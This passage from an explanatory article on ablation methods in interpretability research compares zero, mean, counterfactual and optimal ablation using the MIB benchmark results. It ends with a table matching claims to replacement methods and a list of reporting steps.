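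Whether this is a mistake depends on the claim. The base rate isn't information about the individual prompt, so the result is right if the experimenter wants to know what the component adds within this set. But if the model would otherwise have relied on the component for the base rate too, the result understates the component's contribution. Using equal numbers of prompts for each label solves the problem in this example.

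The risk that trained constants will rebuild parts of the task grows with the number of constants. To replace the output of every head and MLP block in GPT-2 small, an experimenter has to train 18,432 constants at each token position, compared with 64 for one head.

Li and Janson also propose training several constants and using whichever works best on each input. If a few are enough, they argue, the component sorts inputs into a few classes. But choosing the constant by the correct answer can put that answer into the network. Suppose the network answers yes when $A + B$ is positive, and both numbers vary continuously. Replacing $A$ with 100 when the correct answer is yes and −100 when it is no would give the right answer almost every time, although $A$ doesn't sort inputs into two classes.

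*MIB* compared optimal, mean and counterfactual ablation as ways to find circuits. All three results in the table below use edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each connection. The first column shows the AUROC for picking out the connections of a known IOI circuit that the researchers had trained a model to implement. The other columns show how far the circuits' behaviour was from the full model's, averaged over many circuit sizes, so lower is better.

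| Ablation used in the search | Known circuit (higher is better) | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Mean | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

Counterfactual ablation did best in the last three columns, but the benchmark also used it to evaluate every circuit in those columns. Its researchers say they expected this advantage. When the correct connections were known and the evaluation required no ablation, counterfactual ablation scored slightly worse than the other two methods. This comparison covers only one model, and the differences are small.

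The benchmark didn't test the full version of optimal ablation either. Li and Janson train the constants and the circuit together, because the best constants depend on what the circuit keeps. To save computation, MIB trained the constants first and then used them in the gradient estimate. A gradient describes how the network responds to small changes, so it can easily miss that one distant constant disrupts the network less than another. The results are a reason for caution about this simplified version, but they don't settle whether optimal ablation measures importance correctly.

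### Does each ablation test something different?

Miller and colleagues argue that the task can't be separated from the ablation. They recommend zero ablation if researchers want an IOI circuit to include the mechanism that decides a name should come next, and mean ablation if the circuit only has to choose the right name once the model is going to output a name. On this view, the two methods can give different answers without either being wrong.

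Counterfactual ablation depends on the question in the same way. *MIB* gives the example of an IOI counterfactual prompt that replaces a name with a random name. The circuit then has to favor the correct name over a random one, which is a different task from producing the correct name.

This explains many disagreements between zero and mean ablation, but it doesn't solve the problem of spoofing. Mean, resample and optimal ablation over the same set of prompts all remove the information that varies within that set, so they address the same question, yet they give very different loss gaps on IOI. At least some of those gaps must be poor measures of what the component contributed.

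Zeroing is also a crude way to study the mechanism that predicts a name, because it removes every other constant that later layers rely on. It would be better to use a wider set of prompts, including some where the next word isn't a name. The mean or optimal constant would then no longer carry the information that a name always comes next. But grammar and subject matter would vary too, so the ablation would remove more than the mechanism in question. The experimenter therefore has two separate choices to make: the set of prompts, which determines what information to remove, and the replacement value, which determines how much spoofing comes with the removal.

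### Choosing and reporting an ablation

No method meets all four conditions in general, so the choice should depend on the claim.

| Claim | Suitable replacement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer could delete this component | Zero | Measures the loss of constants as well as information |
| The component supplies information that varies across these prompts | Optimal constant, or the mean if training is impractical | The constant may contain facts about the set of prompts |
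| The component carries one particular detail | Counterfactual, with a twin that favours neither answer | Keeps everything the two prompts share |
| Later layers act on the component's value | An activation from a prompt with a different known value | Doesn't measure how well the model would do without the component |
| These components are enough for the task | At least two kinds of replacement | A low score may come from the replacements |
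| The model uses a concept | LEACE, compared with random edits of the same size | Also removes correlated information |

The following steps cover most of what a reader would need to judge the result:

1. State the claim and the set of prompts before running the ablation. Balance the answers within the set if a constant could otherwise supply the base rate.

2. Report every choice on which Miller and colleagues found that published studies differ, not only the replacement value. Also give the metric and, for means, the number of prompts in the average.

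3. Run random controls with the same replacement. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, mean ablation of the units selected for a grammatical rule lowered performance by 7.88%, but mean ablation of random units lowered it by 5.82%. Without the second figure, most of the general disruption would have looked specific to the selected units.

4. Repeat the main test with another replacement, and check that the two values really differ. If the second method is random, use the same draws in every condition, as Gong and colleagues did when they compared each head's effect with and without the main heads. Otherwise, differences between draws can look like differences between conditions.

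5. Take particular care with claims that a set of components is sufficient. When Oskin tested whether components were necessary, zeros, means and resampled values gave similar results, at 81%, 74% and 75%. When the test kept only the selected components, the results were 33%, 5% and 3%. Oskin's finding that eight components can produce a prediction also comes from zeroing everything else at that position, so it may not hold with other replacements.

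6. Report how much results vary between prompts and how far the edit moved the activations, compared with natural variation and with a control position, as Kumaran and colleagues did. If two replacements disagree, give both results and limit the conclusion to what each one tests.
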